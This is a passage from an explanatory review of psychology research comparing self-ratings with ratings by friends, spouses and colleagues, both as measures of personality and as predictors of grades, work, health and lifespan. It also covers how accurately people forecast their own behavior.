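Researchers must choose a criterion for each trait, and the choice depends partly on how observable the trait is. They can count how much a person talks. For anxiety, they can use the person's own reports of feeling anxious, which favor the self, or visible signs of anxiety, which favor observers. Differences in accuracy between visible and hidden traits may therefore partly reflect differences in the criteria.

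Vazire's laboratory test of anxiety was probably biased against the self, because the coders were observers looking for nervous movements, but self-ratings were still more accurate than friends' ratings. This supports the first half of the model more strongly than any study that checks self-ratings against diaries. However, the criterion was a single speech. People remember how they felt the last time they had to speak in public, and their friends may never have seen them do it, so the friends might have done better if the test had covered an ordinary bad week.

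The evidence that friends judge evaluative traits better is harder to interpret, because the evaluative traits in the same study, intelligence and creativity, were also the only abilities. The criterion for intelligence was a test score. Friends may therefore have been more accurate because the traits were evaluative, or because of something about judging abilities, such as having classmates to compare someone with. The Graz studies covered only abilities, measured by tests, and found an advantage for friends mainly in verbal intelligence.

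Sun and Vazire (2019) had the same difficulty with a much larger set of recordings in *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?* They asked whether people notice changes in their own behavior, for example whether a student knows that he was ruder at 4 p.m. than at noon. Students rated four times a day how extraverted, agreeable, conscientious and neurotic they had been during a particular hour. A recorder switched on for 30 seconds every 9.5 minutes between 7 a.m. and 2 a.m., and six assistants rated each student's recordings. The main analysis covered 248 students and 2,938 observations.

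The students' ratings matched the assistants' best for extraversion, next best for conscientiousness, and much less well for neuroticism and agreeableness. According to Singal (2018), who reported on an early version of the paper for the British Psychological Society, Sun and Vazire attributed the weak match for neuroticism to the assistants' ratings, since worry may be inaudible. They thought it plausible that the students lacked insight into their own agreeableness, since other people can hear kindness and rudeness.

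Both explanations are reasonable, but they assume that visibility determines who is right. If the SOKA model is used to decide whether the student or the assistants were wrong, the result can't also test the model. Noise in the assistants' ratings explains only a little. Live Science's *People Don't Know When They're Being Jerks* gives the reliability of the ratings as .93 for extraversion, .76 for conscientiousness, .73 for neuroticism and .62 for agreeableness. A reliability of .62 reduces a correlation to √.62, or 79 percent, of its noise-free size, which would not hide a strong relationship. High agreement among the assistants doesn't rule out a shared error, because six people who can't see a student's face may all mistake quiet anxiety for calm.

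### Whether others know better who is kind or honest

Moral traits should give the model its strongest support. Selfishness, for example, is highly evaluative and shows in behavior. According to Vazire in the Washington University account, bullies feel insecure and want people to like them, and these feelings keep them from seeing how nasty their behavior is. If so, the extra information that helps people judge their own anxiety would make it harder for them to judge their own nastiness.

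Sun and Vazire's results on agreeableness fit this idea only loosely. Some students thought they had been kind when the assistants heard rudeness, and others thought they had been rude when the assistants heard courtesy. Sun told Live Science that the second group may hold themselves to very high standards. More importantly, the comparison did not include friends' ratings, so it can't show that friends judge how considerate someone is better than that person does.

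Friends may be poorly placed to judge a person's faults. People being rated usually choose their own informants, and they seldom choose someone they have treated badly. A man who is warm to his friends and contemptuous of waiters will get good reports from his friends. Agreement between people and their friends about faults is also weak. PsyPost's *Friends tend to agree on their best but not their worst personality* (2022) describes a study in which 463 students named their own best and worst traits, and up to four friends of each student did the same for them. They agreed on the best traits but not on the worst. The model predicts such disagreement, but it would look the same whether the student or the friends were wrong.

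Good criteria for morality are also scarce. Many researchers use economic games, in which players decide how to divide real money. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* cites studies in which players' scores on these games correlated between .57 and .63 with their own scores six weeks later, but only .36 after 124 days. If .36 is the reliability of one game as a measure of lasting generosity, even a perfect judge's ratings of generosity could correlate only about .60 with scores on that game. The same article describes the link between self-reported and observed prosocial behavior as weak and inconsistent, but some of that weakness must come from the games' low reliability.

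People seem to know something about their own honesty. In a die-rolling experiment in *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness*, participants reported their own rolls and earned the most for reporting a six. Those who scored higher on honesty-humility reported lower numbers, which suggests that they cheated less for their own gain. Some of them may also have lied against their own interest, reporting a three or a four after rolling a six because those numbers gave their partner an equal share. A researcher who counts false reports would classify these people as dishonest, although their friends would probably call them generous.

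## Self-ratings and informant ratings as predictors of grades, work, health and lifespan

Researchers have tested whether people's own ratings or someone else's better predict grades, performance at work, artery disease and age at death, which develop over months or decades. Raters judge a person's traits rather than forecast the outcome, and the researchers check whether people with higher ratings went on to get better grades or live longer.

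### One observer against the self

Connelly and Ones made this comparison in the third of their meta-analyses. They collected studies in which an observer had rated a target's traits and a separate source supplied a measure of academic achievement, job performance, or the first impression the target made on strangers. For first impressions, the strangers rated the same trait as the observer, so this measure tests whether, for example, a friend's view of a woman's openness matches the view of people who have just met her.

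They excluded any correlation in which the same person supplied both the trait rating and the criterion, to avoid shared method variance. This rule removed some results from a widely cited 1994 study by Mount, Barrick and Strauss, in which supervisors rated both their employees' personality and their performance.

Where a study had averaged several observers' ratings, Connelly and Ones adjusted the correlation to the value expected for one observer. They corrected for noise in the outcome measure but not in the ratings, so the figures estimate how well one observer's actual rating would predict the outcome. For grades, they compared observer ratings with self-ratings from two earlier meta-analyses, Hough (1992) and Poropat (2009).

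| Trait | Grades: one observer | Grades: self (Hough, Poropat) | Job performance: one observer | Job performance: self | First impressions: one observer | First impressions: self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .41 | .25, .18 | .29 | .20 | .25 | .24 |
| Emotional stability | .27 | .22, .00 | .17 | .11 | .24 | .18 |
| Extraversion | .35 | .08, −.02 | .11 | .11 | .31 | .33 |
| Openness | .18 | .14, .08 | .22 | .04 | .37 | .36 |
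| Agreeableness | .01 | .01, .05 | .17 | .11 | .20 | .22 |

For most traits, one observer's ratings predicted grades and job performance better than self-ratings did, while the two predicted first impressions about equally well. Self-ratings added little predictive power to an observer's rating. A self-rating of conscientiousness accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in job performance, one observer's rating for about 8 percent, and the two together for just under 10 percent. For openness, the self-rating added nothing.

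A separate meta-analysis, *Validity of Observer Ratings of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits* (Oh, Wang and Mount, 2011), reached the same conclusion about work. Observer ratings of all five traits predicted overall job performance. Adding observer ratings to self-ratings improved the predictions, but adding self-ratings to observer ratings did not. The two meta-analyses appeared within a year of each other and drew on a small literature, so they probably share many studies and are not independent confirmations.

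The observers' figures for grades and job performance come from only four to nine samples per trait, with about 1,100 to 3,600 people. Most of the self-rating figures come from about a hundred samples or more. The two sets of studies also involved different people in different schools and jobs, which could account for part of any gap between the figures. Only the studies of first impressions compared self-ratings and observers' ratings of the same people.

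Connelly and Ones probably underestimated how well observer ratings predict job performance compared with self-ratings. Employers tend to hire people who seem conscientious, so employees differ less in conscientiousness than applicants do, which lowers its correlation with performance. Researchers usually correct self-rating studies for this, but the observer studies reported too little information for Connelly and Ones to do the same.

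The least trustworthy figure in the table is the .35 correlation between extraversion and grades. Results varied widely between studies. The strongest correlations came from ratings by high school principals, references and interviewers, while those from friends and classmates were much lower and sometimes negative. Connelly and Ones suggest that a pupil who is lively and assertive with a principal is probably trying to get ahead, so the principal's rating of extraversion partly reflects conscientiousness. Principals and references may also have known the pupil's marks and based their ratings partly on them.

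### Why observers predict performance better

Every figure in the table is for one observer, so averaging can't explain the observers' lead. Averaging several observers' ratings would widen it. Connelly and Ones estimate that conscientiousness ratings averaged over an unlimited number of colleagues would correlate .55 with job performance. Their figures imply a correlation of about .40 for three colleagues and .45 for five, compared with .20 for a self-rating.

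Self-flattery is a more natural explanation, because if some people exaggerate how hardworking they are and others don't, self-ratings will put people in the wrong order. Connelly and Ones doubt that this is the whole explanation, because self-flattery should also have weakened the match between self-ratings and strangers' impressions, and it didn't. They also cite a 1998 study in which McCrae and colleagues interviewed couples about items on which one spouse's self-rating differed from the other's rating of them. The usual reasons were that the two had understood the item differently or had thought of different occasions. Almost nobody mentioned deliberate faking, though people may be reluctant to admit it, and they can't report flattery they are unaware of.

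The result for first impressions is also weaker evidence against self-flattery than it seems. A man who overestimates how organized he is may present himself that way to strangers and briefly convince them, which would raise both his self-rating and their ratings of him. His employer would be harder to convince, because the employer sees whether he finishes his reports.

Observers may also have predicted performance better because they knew the target in the setting where researchers measured it. The observers in the job studies were mostly colleagues, and those in the grade studies were people such as classmates and principals. A woman who is meticulous at work and careless at home might rate herself as moderately conscientious, while her colleagues would rate her as highly conscientious and predict her job performance better. This could also explain why observers predicted first impressions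 no better than self-ratings did, since a friend has no special knowledge of how someone behaves with strangers.

To separate these explanations, researchers need observers who don't know the target at work. Earlier studies of job performance had always used coworkers, according to *Want better employees?* (2012), a news summary. Connelly and Hülsheger (2012), in *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality?*, collected ratings of 97 people from 291 raters, some of whom knew the person only outside work. Ratings from this outside group still predicted job performance better than self-ratings did. Connelly and Ones cite what appears to be an earlier version of the study, in which friends' ratings predicted performance about as well as observers' ratings had in the meta-analysis.

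Connelly and Hülsheger then combined their results with earlier meta-analyses. What only colleagues knew about a person did not improve predictions beyond what all raters saw, except for openness. People who overestimated their own agreeableness and conscientiousness performed worse at work. This supports the view that self-ratings contain distortions that differ from person to person.

Distortion in self-ratings is therefore the better-supported explanation, but much of the support comes from 97 people. With a sample of that size, an observed correlation of .29 is compatible with a true value from about .10 to .46. Raters from outside work may also know more about a person's job than the design allows for, because people tell their friends about missed deadlines and promotions.

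These studies mostly measure job performance with ratings, which depend heavily on who does the rating. *An integrative approach to more nuanced estimates of personality–job–performance relations* (Wihler, Blickle and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2010 analysis of performance ratings by bosses, peers, subordinates and the employees themselves. Differences between individual raters accounted for 62 percent of the variation, and the type of rater for another 19 percent. General performance and its specific dimensions accounted for between 3 and 8 percent. An observer who predicts these ratings well may therefore be predicting other observers' opinions rather than how well the employee works.

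### Arteries and death records

Medical outcomes avoid this problem because no supervisor or teacher decides them. *Your Friends Know How Long You Will Live* (Jackson, Connolly and colleagues, 2015) used data from a study that followed 600 people from their mid-twenties, starting between 1935 and 1938, until 2013. The psychologist E. Lowell Kelly had asked three to eight friends of each couple to rate the partners' personalities (Pacific Standard, *Your Friends Sort of Know When You'll Die*). Some of these friends had been in the wedding party (Washington University in St. Louis, *Friends know how long you'll live, study finds*).

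Friends' ratings predicted lifespan better than self-ratings did. Men whose friends rated them as more conscientious and open lived longer, as did women whose friends rated them as more emotionally stable and agreeable. Pacific Standard reports that the most conscientious men had a mortality risk about 30 percent lower than the average man in the study, and that the most emotionally stable and most agreeable women had a risk about 15 percent lower.

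Jackson and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to averaging. Luan, Poorthuis and colleagues (2019) add in *Unique predictive power of other-rated personality* that a single friend's rating did not predict longevity in Jackson's study. The study therefore shows that the combined ratings of several friends can contain information about a person's lifespan that the person's own rating lacks, but not that any one friend knows more than the person does. The difference between men and women is also uncertain, because the study included only about 300 of each.

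In *Hostile Personality Traits and Coronary Artery Calcification in Middle-Aged and Older Married Couples*, Smith, Uchino and colleagues (2007) compared self-ratings with ratings from a single observer, the spouse, so averaging across observers could not have made the observer ratings more accurate. They recruited 300 couples without diagnosed heart disease from the Salt Lake City area and scanned their coronary arteries for calcium, an early sign of disease. Husbands and wives each rated themselves and their spouse on angry hostility (how readily someone feels anger) and antagonism (how argumentative, mistrustful and cold someone is).

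Self-ratings of both traits were unrelated to calcium. Spouses' ratings of both traits predicted it, but only in the older group, where each trait accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in calcium. The links remained after Smith and colleagues adjusted for smoking, alcohol, blood fats and other risk factors. When they analyzed the two traits together, only antagonism still predicted calcium.

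This result bears on an older dispute over whether hostility causes heart disease by damaging the arteries. Five earlier studies had compared people's hostility with calcium in their arteries, with conflicting results. The most recent, a large one, found no link, and some researchers concluded that hostility probably does not cause heart disease in this way. But all five studies relied on self-ratings. If hostile people don't see or won't admit their hostility, such studies would miss a real link.

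The spouses could not have based their ratings on the outcome, because they couldn't see calcium and none of the couples knew of any heart disease. But a spouse's rating of antagonism may partly describe the marriage. A wife in an unhappy marriage might rate her husband as cold and argumentative, and years of quarrels might harm his arteries whoever starts them. Her rating would then predict his disease without being an accurate judgment of his general character.

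### Outcomes that favor the self or the informant

Luan and colleagues followed young people from the Munich area for 18 years. In the first ratings, at age 12, a group of 186 rated their own Big Five traits, and a parent and a best friend rated them too. At 17 they rated themselves again, and both parents rated them. At 29, a total of 153 reported on their education, income, mood, relationships and behavior. The researchers put the self-rating and one other person's rating into the same regression to measure what each rating predicts with the other held constant.

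Other people's ratings predicted education far better than self-ratings did. A mother's rating of her child's openness at 17 had a standardized coefficient of .55 for educational level at 29, compared with .11 for the child's self-rating. (A standardized coefficient is the expected change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when the rating rises by one standard deviation.) A best friend's rating at 12 had a coefficient of .34, compared with practically zero for the self-rating. Fathers' ratings of higher neuroticism in their children at 17 predicted lower income at 29, but self-ratings did not.

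Self-ratings predicted feelings better than informant ratings did. Twelve-year-olds who rated themselves as more neurotic or less extraverted reported more depression at 29, and their parents' and friends' ratings did not improve the prediction. Self-rated agreeableness at both ages also predicted fewer moral transgressions, such as stealing or driving drunk. But all the outcomes were self-reported, so shared method variance probably favored self-ratings in predicting depression. This bias matters less for education, because people seldom misreport whether they went to university.

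German schools begin sorting pupils into academic and vocational tracks at around age ten, so parents who rated a twelve-year-old's openness often knew which track the child was in. Some of the parents' accuracy may have come from this knowledge rather than from insight into the child's personality.

Oddly, among teenagers whose mothers rated them equally conscientious at 17, those who rated themselves as more conscientious reached a lower level of education, with a coefficient of −.41. Without controlling for mothers' ratings, the correlation was only −.08. This resembles Connelly and Hülsheger's finding that people who overestimated themselves performed worse at work.

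Oltmanns, Ruggero and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Personality in the Mental and Physical Health of World Trade Center Responders*, compared self-ratings and informant ratings as predictors of a wider range of outcomes. They studied 283 responders to the September 11, 2001 attacks, two-thirds of them in law enforcement, and one informant for each responder. Seventy percent of the informants were spouses. The researchers averaged most outcomes over three years.

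| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | Ratings that predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Stressful events | Interview, with severity scored by a panel | Self only |
| Everyday functioning | Interview, scored by a panel | Self only |
| Mental disorders | Structured diagnostic interview | Both, each adding to the other |
| Treatment costs | Costs of visits, procedures and medication | Both, each adding to the other |
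| Daily steps | Motion sensor worn at the waist for two weeks a year | Informant; self added nothing significant |
| Body mass index | Height and weight measured at visits | Informant only |

Self-rated neuroticism was the strongest predictor of diagnoses, and people who scored higher on it had about eight times the odds of post-traumatic stress disorder. Informants' ratings of agreeableness and conscientiousness improved the prediction of several disorders. Each of post-traumatic stress disorder, panic disorder and major depression affected only 6 to 8 percent of responders, about 20 people, so the estimates for individual disorders are imprecise.

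Each additional standard deviation in informant-rated conscientiousness was associated with 616 more steps a day (the average was 6,134), compared with only 45 more for self-rated conscientiousness. Informants' ratings clearly predicted activity, but it is less clear that they predicted it better than self-ratings did. The difference between the two effects is only about 1.8 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

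The results depended on how directly each outcome relied on the responder's account. Panels scored stress and functioning from what responders had told interviewers, so shared method variance may have favored self-ratings. Informants did best on steps and weight, which instruments recorded but a spouse can also see. Seeing her husband on the sofa every evening may lead a wife to rate him low on self-discipline, and people often assume that heavier people lack self-control. Her rating would then predict his weight partly because his weight had influenced it.

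Informants in this study also rated responders 0.24 to 0.49 standard deviations less favorably than responders rated themselves on all five traits. Kim and colleagues found almost no such difference on average across 152 samples, so the gap may be specific to this group.

### Trait, reputation and identity

Showing that observers predict an outcome better doesn't reveal which part of their ratings does the predicting. In 2016 McAbee and Connelly proposed the trait-reputation-identity model, which divides ratings into parts when a person rates herself and at least two observers rate her. Wihler and colleagues describe the four parts, which the model treats as unrelated to one another:

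- The trait (T) is what the person and the observers all agree on.
- Her identity (I) is what only she believes about herself.
- Her reputation (R) is what the observers agree on but she does not share.
- Each observer's unique view (U) is what only that observer believes.

In a simplified version, with t, i, r and u as the loadings on each part,

self-rating = t·T + i·I + noise

observer's rating = t·T + r·R + u·U + noise

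A self-rating and an observer's rating share only the trait, so their correlation is t². Two observers' ratings share both the trait and the reputation, so their correlation is t² + r². Reputation is therefore whatever makes observers agree more with one another than with the person's self-rating. Separating it from an observer's unique view requires at least two observers.

In Connelly and Ones's earlier figures for conscientiousness, two colleagues' ratings correlated .44 with each other, but a colleague's rating correlated only .24 with the self-rating. Under this simplified model, t² is .24 and r² is .20, so almost half of what colleagues agree on is a reputation that the person doesn't share. If job performance correlated .30 with the trait and .30 with the reputation, a colleague's rating would correlate .28 with performance and a self-rating .15. Relatives' ratings correlated more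 with the self-rating (.57) than with one another (.43), which leaves no room for a reputation in this model.

The first large test of how the parts of personality ratings relate to outcomes, by Connelly and colleagues (2021), used grades and several kinds of job performance. According to Wihler and colleagues, reputation was related to the outcomes in 13 of 20 tests, and the trait in only 4. This suggests that observers predict performance better mainly because they see things the target doesn't.

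The part of the ratings that observers share but the target doesn't could be a blind spot, such as a man's failure to notice how often he lets people down, or an undeserved reputation that affects how teachers and supervisors treat him. The model can't separate the two. Studies with outcomes that nobody decides, such as lifespan, are better suited to separating them, but researchers would need several observers per person, and Smith and colleagues had only one.

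Other evidence suggests that the trait matters more. Blickle and colleagues (2018) studied the motivation to engage in office politics and found that only the part of the ratings on which targets and observers agreed was related to career success. Wihler and colleagues suggest that the 2021 tests may have found little effect of the trait because they used broad traits to predict specific outcomes. They collected ratings from 571 employees and two coworkers of each, divided both the personality and performance ratings into shared and unique parts, and matched each trait with a closely related kind of performance, such as conscientiousness with dedication to the job. For all five traits, the shared part of the personality ratings predicted the shared part of the performance ratings. But the same three people rated both personality and performance, so a high opinion of the employee shared by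 all three could have raised both sets of ratings.

Ratings from more than one person can also correct an estimate without anyone having to decide who is right. People who rate themselves as emotionally stable also tend to report being satisfied with their lives, but some people may give cheerful answers to both questions. To address this, Mõttus and colleagues (2024) had both participants and people who knew them well rate the participants' personality and life satisfaction, as Kara-Yakoubian (2024) describes in *How personality traits predict life satisfaction*. The samples included 20,886 Estonian speakers, 768 Russian speakers in Estonia and 600 English speakers from various European countries.

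With two raters, a researcher can correlate a person's own rating of emotional stability with an informant's rating of that person's life satisfaction, so that one person's cheerful answering doesn't affect both measures. This correlation underestimates the true correlation because each rating contains errors that the other rater doesn't share. A standard correction divides it by the square root of the product of the self-informant correlations for the trait and for satisfaction.

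Suppose self-ratings of stability and satisfaction correlate .50, and self-rated stability correlates .27 with informant-rated satisfaction. If self-ratings and informant ratings correlate .50 for stability and .45 for satisfaction, the corrected correlation between stability and satisfaction is .27 / √(.50 × .45), or about .57. People's tendency to answer cheerfully inflated the original .50, but noise lowered it by more. In other data, the correction could just as easily reduce the estimate.

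Mõttus and colleagues found that life satisfaction was strongly related to emotional stability, extraversion and conscientiousness, and that informants' ratings showed similar patterns to self-ratings. Mõttus told Kara-Yakoubian that traits predicted life satisfaction more accurately than other personality researchers had expected. The researchers also had ratings from about ten years earlier for 514 of the Estonians, and the relationships between traits and life satisfaction had stayed stable.

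The correction assumes that the two raters' errors are unrelated, which is doubtful when they live together. A husband who exaggerates his troubles every evening may persuade his wife that he is anxious and dissatisfied. His exaggeration would then affect her ratings as well as his own, and so the cross-rater correlation.

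## Predicting one's own future choices

A friend's rating of someone's conscientiousness can help predict her work over a period of years, but it is harder to predict whether she will give blood next Thursday. She knows what she intends to do, and trait ratings don't include that information. Research on self-prediction, or forecasting one's own behavior, is largely about how much knowing one's intentions improves these forecasts.

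### Forecasts of generosity

Most people say they are more likely than their peers to do something kind. They can't nearly all be right, but this alone doesn't show whether they overestimate themselves or underestimate others. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) compared people's predictions about themselves and about their peers with what people did.

The overview *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) gives the results of three studies. In one, students predicted whether they would buy a daffodil in a coming American Cancer Society charity drive, and how many of their peers would. In another, students predicted their own and others' choices in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The third study looked at voting in a US presidential election.

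| Act | Said they would do it | Forecast for peers | Did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in the game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting | 90% | 67% | 61% |

People's forecasts for themselves were too high by 40, 23 and 29 percentage points, while their forecasts for peers were too high by 13, 3 and 6. If anything, they were slightly generous rather than cynical about others, and their large error was in what they expected of themselves.

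Asking for a yes or no could explain some of this error. Suppose every student in a class knows she has a 60 percent chance of buying a daffodil. All of them would sensibly answer yes, and 60 percent would then buy one, so the class would seem to have overpredicted by 40 points despite knowing their chances exactly. In the actual study, if everyone who said yes had at least an even chance of buying a daffodil, at least 41.5 percent of the students would have bought one, and 43 percent did. The result is therefore compatible with perfect self-knowledge only if almost all the students who said yes were close to undecided, which is hard to believe. People also overestimate themselves when researchers ask for a probability instead of a yes or no.

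### Telling voters from nonvoters

These percentages measure mean-level bias. A student might overstate her chance of voting and still know better than anyone else whether she is more likely to vote than her roommate. *The mixed blessings of self-knowledge in behavioral prediction* (Epley and Dunning, 2006) reports experiments in which people overestimated how likely they were to do desirable things such as voting, while their predictions of peers were about right on average. But self-predictions correlated more strongly with who went on to act, so they were better at telling people apart despite the bias, as in the exercise example where all five people added two hours.

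Self-predictions can be only slightly better than peer predictions at distinguishing people who will do something from those who won't. Dunning describes a voting study in which people's predictions of their own voting correlated .51 with whether they voted, while predictions by peers, who had only five pieces of information about each person's view of the election, correlated .48. He concludes that peers overall do at least as well as the self on this measure, a conclusion more favorable to observers than that of the 2006 paper.

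The peers' success is less surprising given that they relied partly on the voters' self-knowledge. In the study in the table, for instance, the voters told the peers how interested they were in the election and how pleased they would be if their candidate won. An outsider who had to guess at a voter's interest would probably do worse. Still, the comparison suggests that once an observer knows a few such facts, the voter's own forecast is hardly more informative than the observer's.

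### How long a romance will last

Observers who know a person well sometimes make better predictions than the person does. Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross asked university students who were dating, along with their roommates and parents, to predict how long the relationship would last. They presented the study at a conference that Newswise (1997) covered and published it in 1999. The students were more optimistic and more confident than either group of observers, but their predictions were the least accurate. The roommates' predictions were the most accurate. MacDonald and Ross thought that the students focused on the relationship's strengths, while observers saw both its strengths and its weaknesses more clearly.

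A forecaster can predict fairly well how long a couple will stay together without knowing much about them. If many student romances end within months, anyone who expects all of them to be short will make smaller errors than a hopeful student, even without being able to tell which couples will last. Parents may have known little more than that such romances are often short. Roommates probably knew more, since they see the quarrels and hear one side of the phone calls. This is consistent with roommates predicting better than parents, although parents may also have been too hopeful for their own reasons.

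Staying in a relationship also differs from buying a flower because the other person can end the relationship. Even a student who firmly intends to stay cannot be sure that her boyfriend does too.

People may know a base rate, which is how often something happens among similar people or cases, and not apply it to themselves. Macmillan Learning, a textbook publisher, describes a survey by Baker and Emery of 137 people applying for marriage licenses. The applicants correctly estimated that about half of marriages end in divorce, but most put their own chance at zero. Some of these couples surely had a risk well below half, but hardly any can have had no risk.

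### Allowing for the situation

In a 2013 study by Emily Balcetis and Dunning, students read about an experiment in which a research assistant spills a box of jigsaw puzzle pieces. They estimated how likely they would be to help pick up the pieces, and what percentage of other students would help. In one version, the student was alone with the assistant, and in the other, the student was sitting in a group of three. People are generally less likely to help when others are present, because each person hesitates and takes the others' hesitation as a sign that nothing needs doing. The researchers also carried out the experiment itself.

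| | Alone | In a group of three | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for oneself | About 90% | About 90% | About 0 |
| Forecast for others | 72% | 50% | 22 points |
| Students who helped | 50% | 23% | 27 points |

The students almost exactly predicted how much being in a group would reduce other people's helping, but they expected it to have no effect on themselves. Their forecasts for others were still too high, by 22 points for someone alone and 27 points for someone in a group. In this study, then, people could predict how a situation changes others' behavior but not how common that behavior is. The students' forecasts for themselves were too high by about 40 and 67 points. Because they estimated likelihoods, these errors can't come from rounding a 60 percent chance up to a yes.

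People know that others give in to the smell of fresh cookies and are influenced by crowds, but they see their own behavior as the product of their character and plans. Dunning calls this misguided exceptionalism. In Helzer and Dunning's study of exam forecasts, people predicting someone else's score appropriately relied on that person's past results, but when predicting their own, they gave too much weight to the score they were aiming for.

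This bias may vary between cultures. At a summer school on Mallorca, children predicted how many candies they would give to other children if asked, and a week later researchers asked them to give some. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave many fewer than they had predicted, while children from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave as many as they had predicted. Both groups predicted their peers' giving accurately. Dunning attributes the difference to how much a culture emphasizes personal autonomy rather than social obligations, though children from different countries differ in other ways too.

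### From intention to forecast

In 2006 Derek Koehler and Connie Poon proposed an account of how people predict their own choices. Suppose someone asks Maria whether she will give blood at a campus clinic in two weeks. Her chance of going is hard to work out, but she knows immediately how much she wants to, so she starts from that. If she is keen to go, she gives a high estimate. She may then lower it a little because she has an exam that week, but usually not by enough. Whether she goes will also depend on things that have little to do with how she feels now, such as whether anyone reminds her, how long the line is and whether a friend is going. These things affect what Koehler and Poon call translatability, or how easily an intention turns into an act.

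The account implies that strengthening an intention should raise people's forecasts more than it changes what they do, and that making the act easier should change what they do more than it raises their forecasts. Koehler and Poon tested both implications by asking people whether they would take part in a later online survey for a student's research. People told that their participation was crucial to the project had stronger intentions and gave higher forecasts than people told it was merely helpful, but they were hardly more likely to take part. A reminder just before the survey opened had little effect on forecasts but a substantial effect on participation.

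Koehler, White and John (2010) argue in *Good Intentions, Optimistic Self-Predictions, and Missed Opportunities* that people underuse aids that would help them carry out their plans, because they underestimate how much those aids help. According to Dunning's account of their research, people offered a budgeting service with savings tips and constant monitoring of their finances thought it would make almost no difference to whether they met their own budget. It made people randomly assigned to it about 11 percent more likely to do so. People asked to judge its effect on others guessed 17 percent.

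Strengthening people's intentions changes their behavior, but by less than it changes the intentions. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis covered 47 experiments in which researchers succeeded in strengthening intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by .66 standard deviations and changed behavior by .36. In a 2016 review of the wider literature, *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb again concluded that people don't always do what they intend. People whose forecasts closely follow their intentions are therefore relying too heavily on a moderately good predictor.

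Like Cronbach's judges, a person with only a moderately good clue to what she will do should keep her forecast close to the average for people like her. If 20 percent of students give blood, as in one of Koehler and Poon's studies, even a keen student should probably start from 20 percent and adjust upward for her enthusiasm.

### Obstacles people can see coming

The most obvious explanation for the overestimate is that people forget about obstacles or underestimate them. Poon, Koehler and Buehler tested both possibilities. They questioned shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home or gardening project, and telephoned residents of the Waterloo region of Ontario about something they hoped to do within three months but hadn't yet started. Participants estimated their chance of finishing in time, rated how strongly they intended to, and rated how likely obstacles or other demands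 were to stop them. The researchers later asked whether they had finished.

The 130 shoppers reached again had given an average forecast of 92 percent, but 75 percent finished within the 30 days. Of the 87 who had said they were 100 percent certain, 85 percent finished in that time. In the telephone survey, the average forecast was 67 percent, but only 31 percent of 266 people did what they had planned. Participants reported their own outcomes, and people are more likely to exaggerate what they have finished than to understate it, so the real gap may be wider. Being older did not seem to help, since people aged 40 and over overestimated by 38 points and younger people by 33.

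The results did not support the idea that people overestimate because they overlook obstacles. Some participants rated the obstacles before making their forecasts, which should have brought the obstacles to mind, but this made no significant difference. In the telephone survey, people overestimated by 36 points whichever question came first. The results also did not support the idea that people underestimate the obstacles. After the three months, participants rated the effect of obstacles at 6.0 on a ten-point scale, compared with the 5.8 they had expected, and the effect of other demands at 6.5, compared with 6.3.

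Poon and colleagues concluded that people can acknowledge possible obstacles and still put too much weight on their current intentions. In the telephone survey, predicted completion rose more steeply with the strength of people's intentions than actual completion did. The evidence from the store was weaker, because nearly 80 percent of the shoppers gave their intentions the highest rating. Those shoppers predicted a 97 percent chance of finishing, and 79 percent finished. The others predicted a 73 percent chance, and 63 percent finished.

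People correctly predicted how much would get in the way on average, but not how much each person would be affected. Expected and later ratings correlated only .23 across people for obstacles and .35 for competing demands. Thinking harder about one's own obstacles may therefore not help much, because many can't be foreseen. The remedy is to ask how often plans of this kind work out. Psychologists call this the outside view, and they call relying on the details of one's own plan the inside view. The distinction also matters for forecasts of how long a task will take.

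An observer who doesn't know how determined Maria is can't overweight her determination, which is probably part of why people with less information make less biased forecasts. Asking someone close to Maria may therefore not remove the bias. If she has convinced her sister that nothing will keep her from the clinic, her sister may make the same mistake.

### Forecasts that change the act

Predicting one's own behavior can change that behavior and so make the prediction more accurate, an advantage that observers lack. Steven Sherman showed this in 1980. *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) describes one of his experiments, in which he asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Forty-nine percent said they would. When later asked to do it, 31 percent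 of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4 percent of those who had not.

These people's forecast was 45 points above the 4 percent agreement rate for people whom nobody had questioned. But making the prediction led many of them to agree, so their forecast was only 18 points too high. Sherman called such errors self-erasing. An observer who knew the normal rate and forecast 4 percent for the same people would have been 27 points too low. Their own forecast was closer, even though it reflected no better knowledge of how people usually behave.

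On the evening before the 1984 US presidential election, Greenwald and colleagues tested whether asking people to predict if they will vote makes them more likely to do so. They telephoned 60 students registered on campus and asked a random 32 of them whether they expected to vote. All 32 said yes. Between 81 and 88 percent of them voted, compared with 57 to 64 percent of the 28 students who weren't asked. These figures come from official voter rolls, and the ranges depend on how one counts the few students who said they had voted elsewhere. The prediction of 100 percent was therefore too high by about 12 to 19 points, but would have been too high by about 36 to 43 if those students had voted at the same rate as the ones who weren't asked. The effect on voting was only just significant, and it fell slightly short of significance under a stricter version of the test. The same procedure had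 no significant effect on registering to vote.

Later reviews, which included many more studies, suggest that these early results exaggerate the effect. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, judged it moderate. Wood, Conner and Miles (2016), in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, combined 116 tests and found a small average effect, d = 0.24. Wilding, Conner and colleagues, in *Can answering questions change health behaviours?*, reviewed 96 studies and found a smaller one, g = 0.14. (g is nearly the same measure as Cohen's d.) By a standard conversion, if half of people would do something anyway, an effect of 0.24 raises the share to about 61 percent, and an effect of 0.14 raises it to about 56 percent. By the same conversion, Sherman's jump from 4 to 31 percent corresponds to a d of about 1.3.

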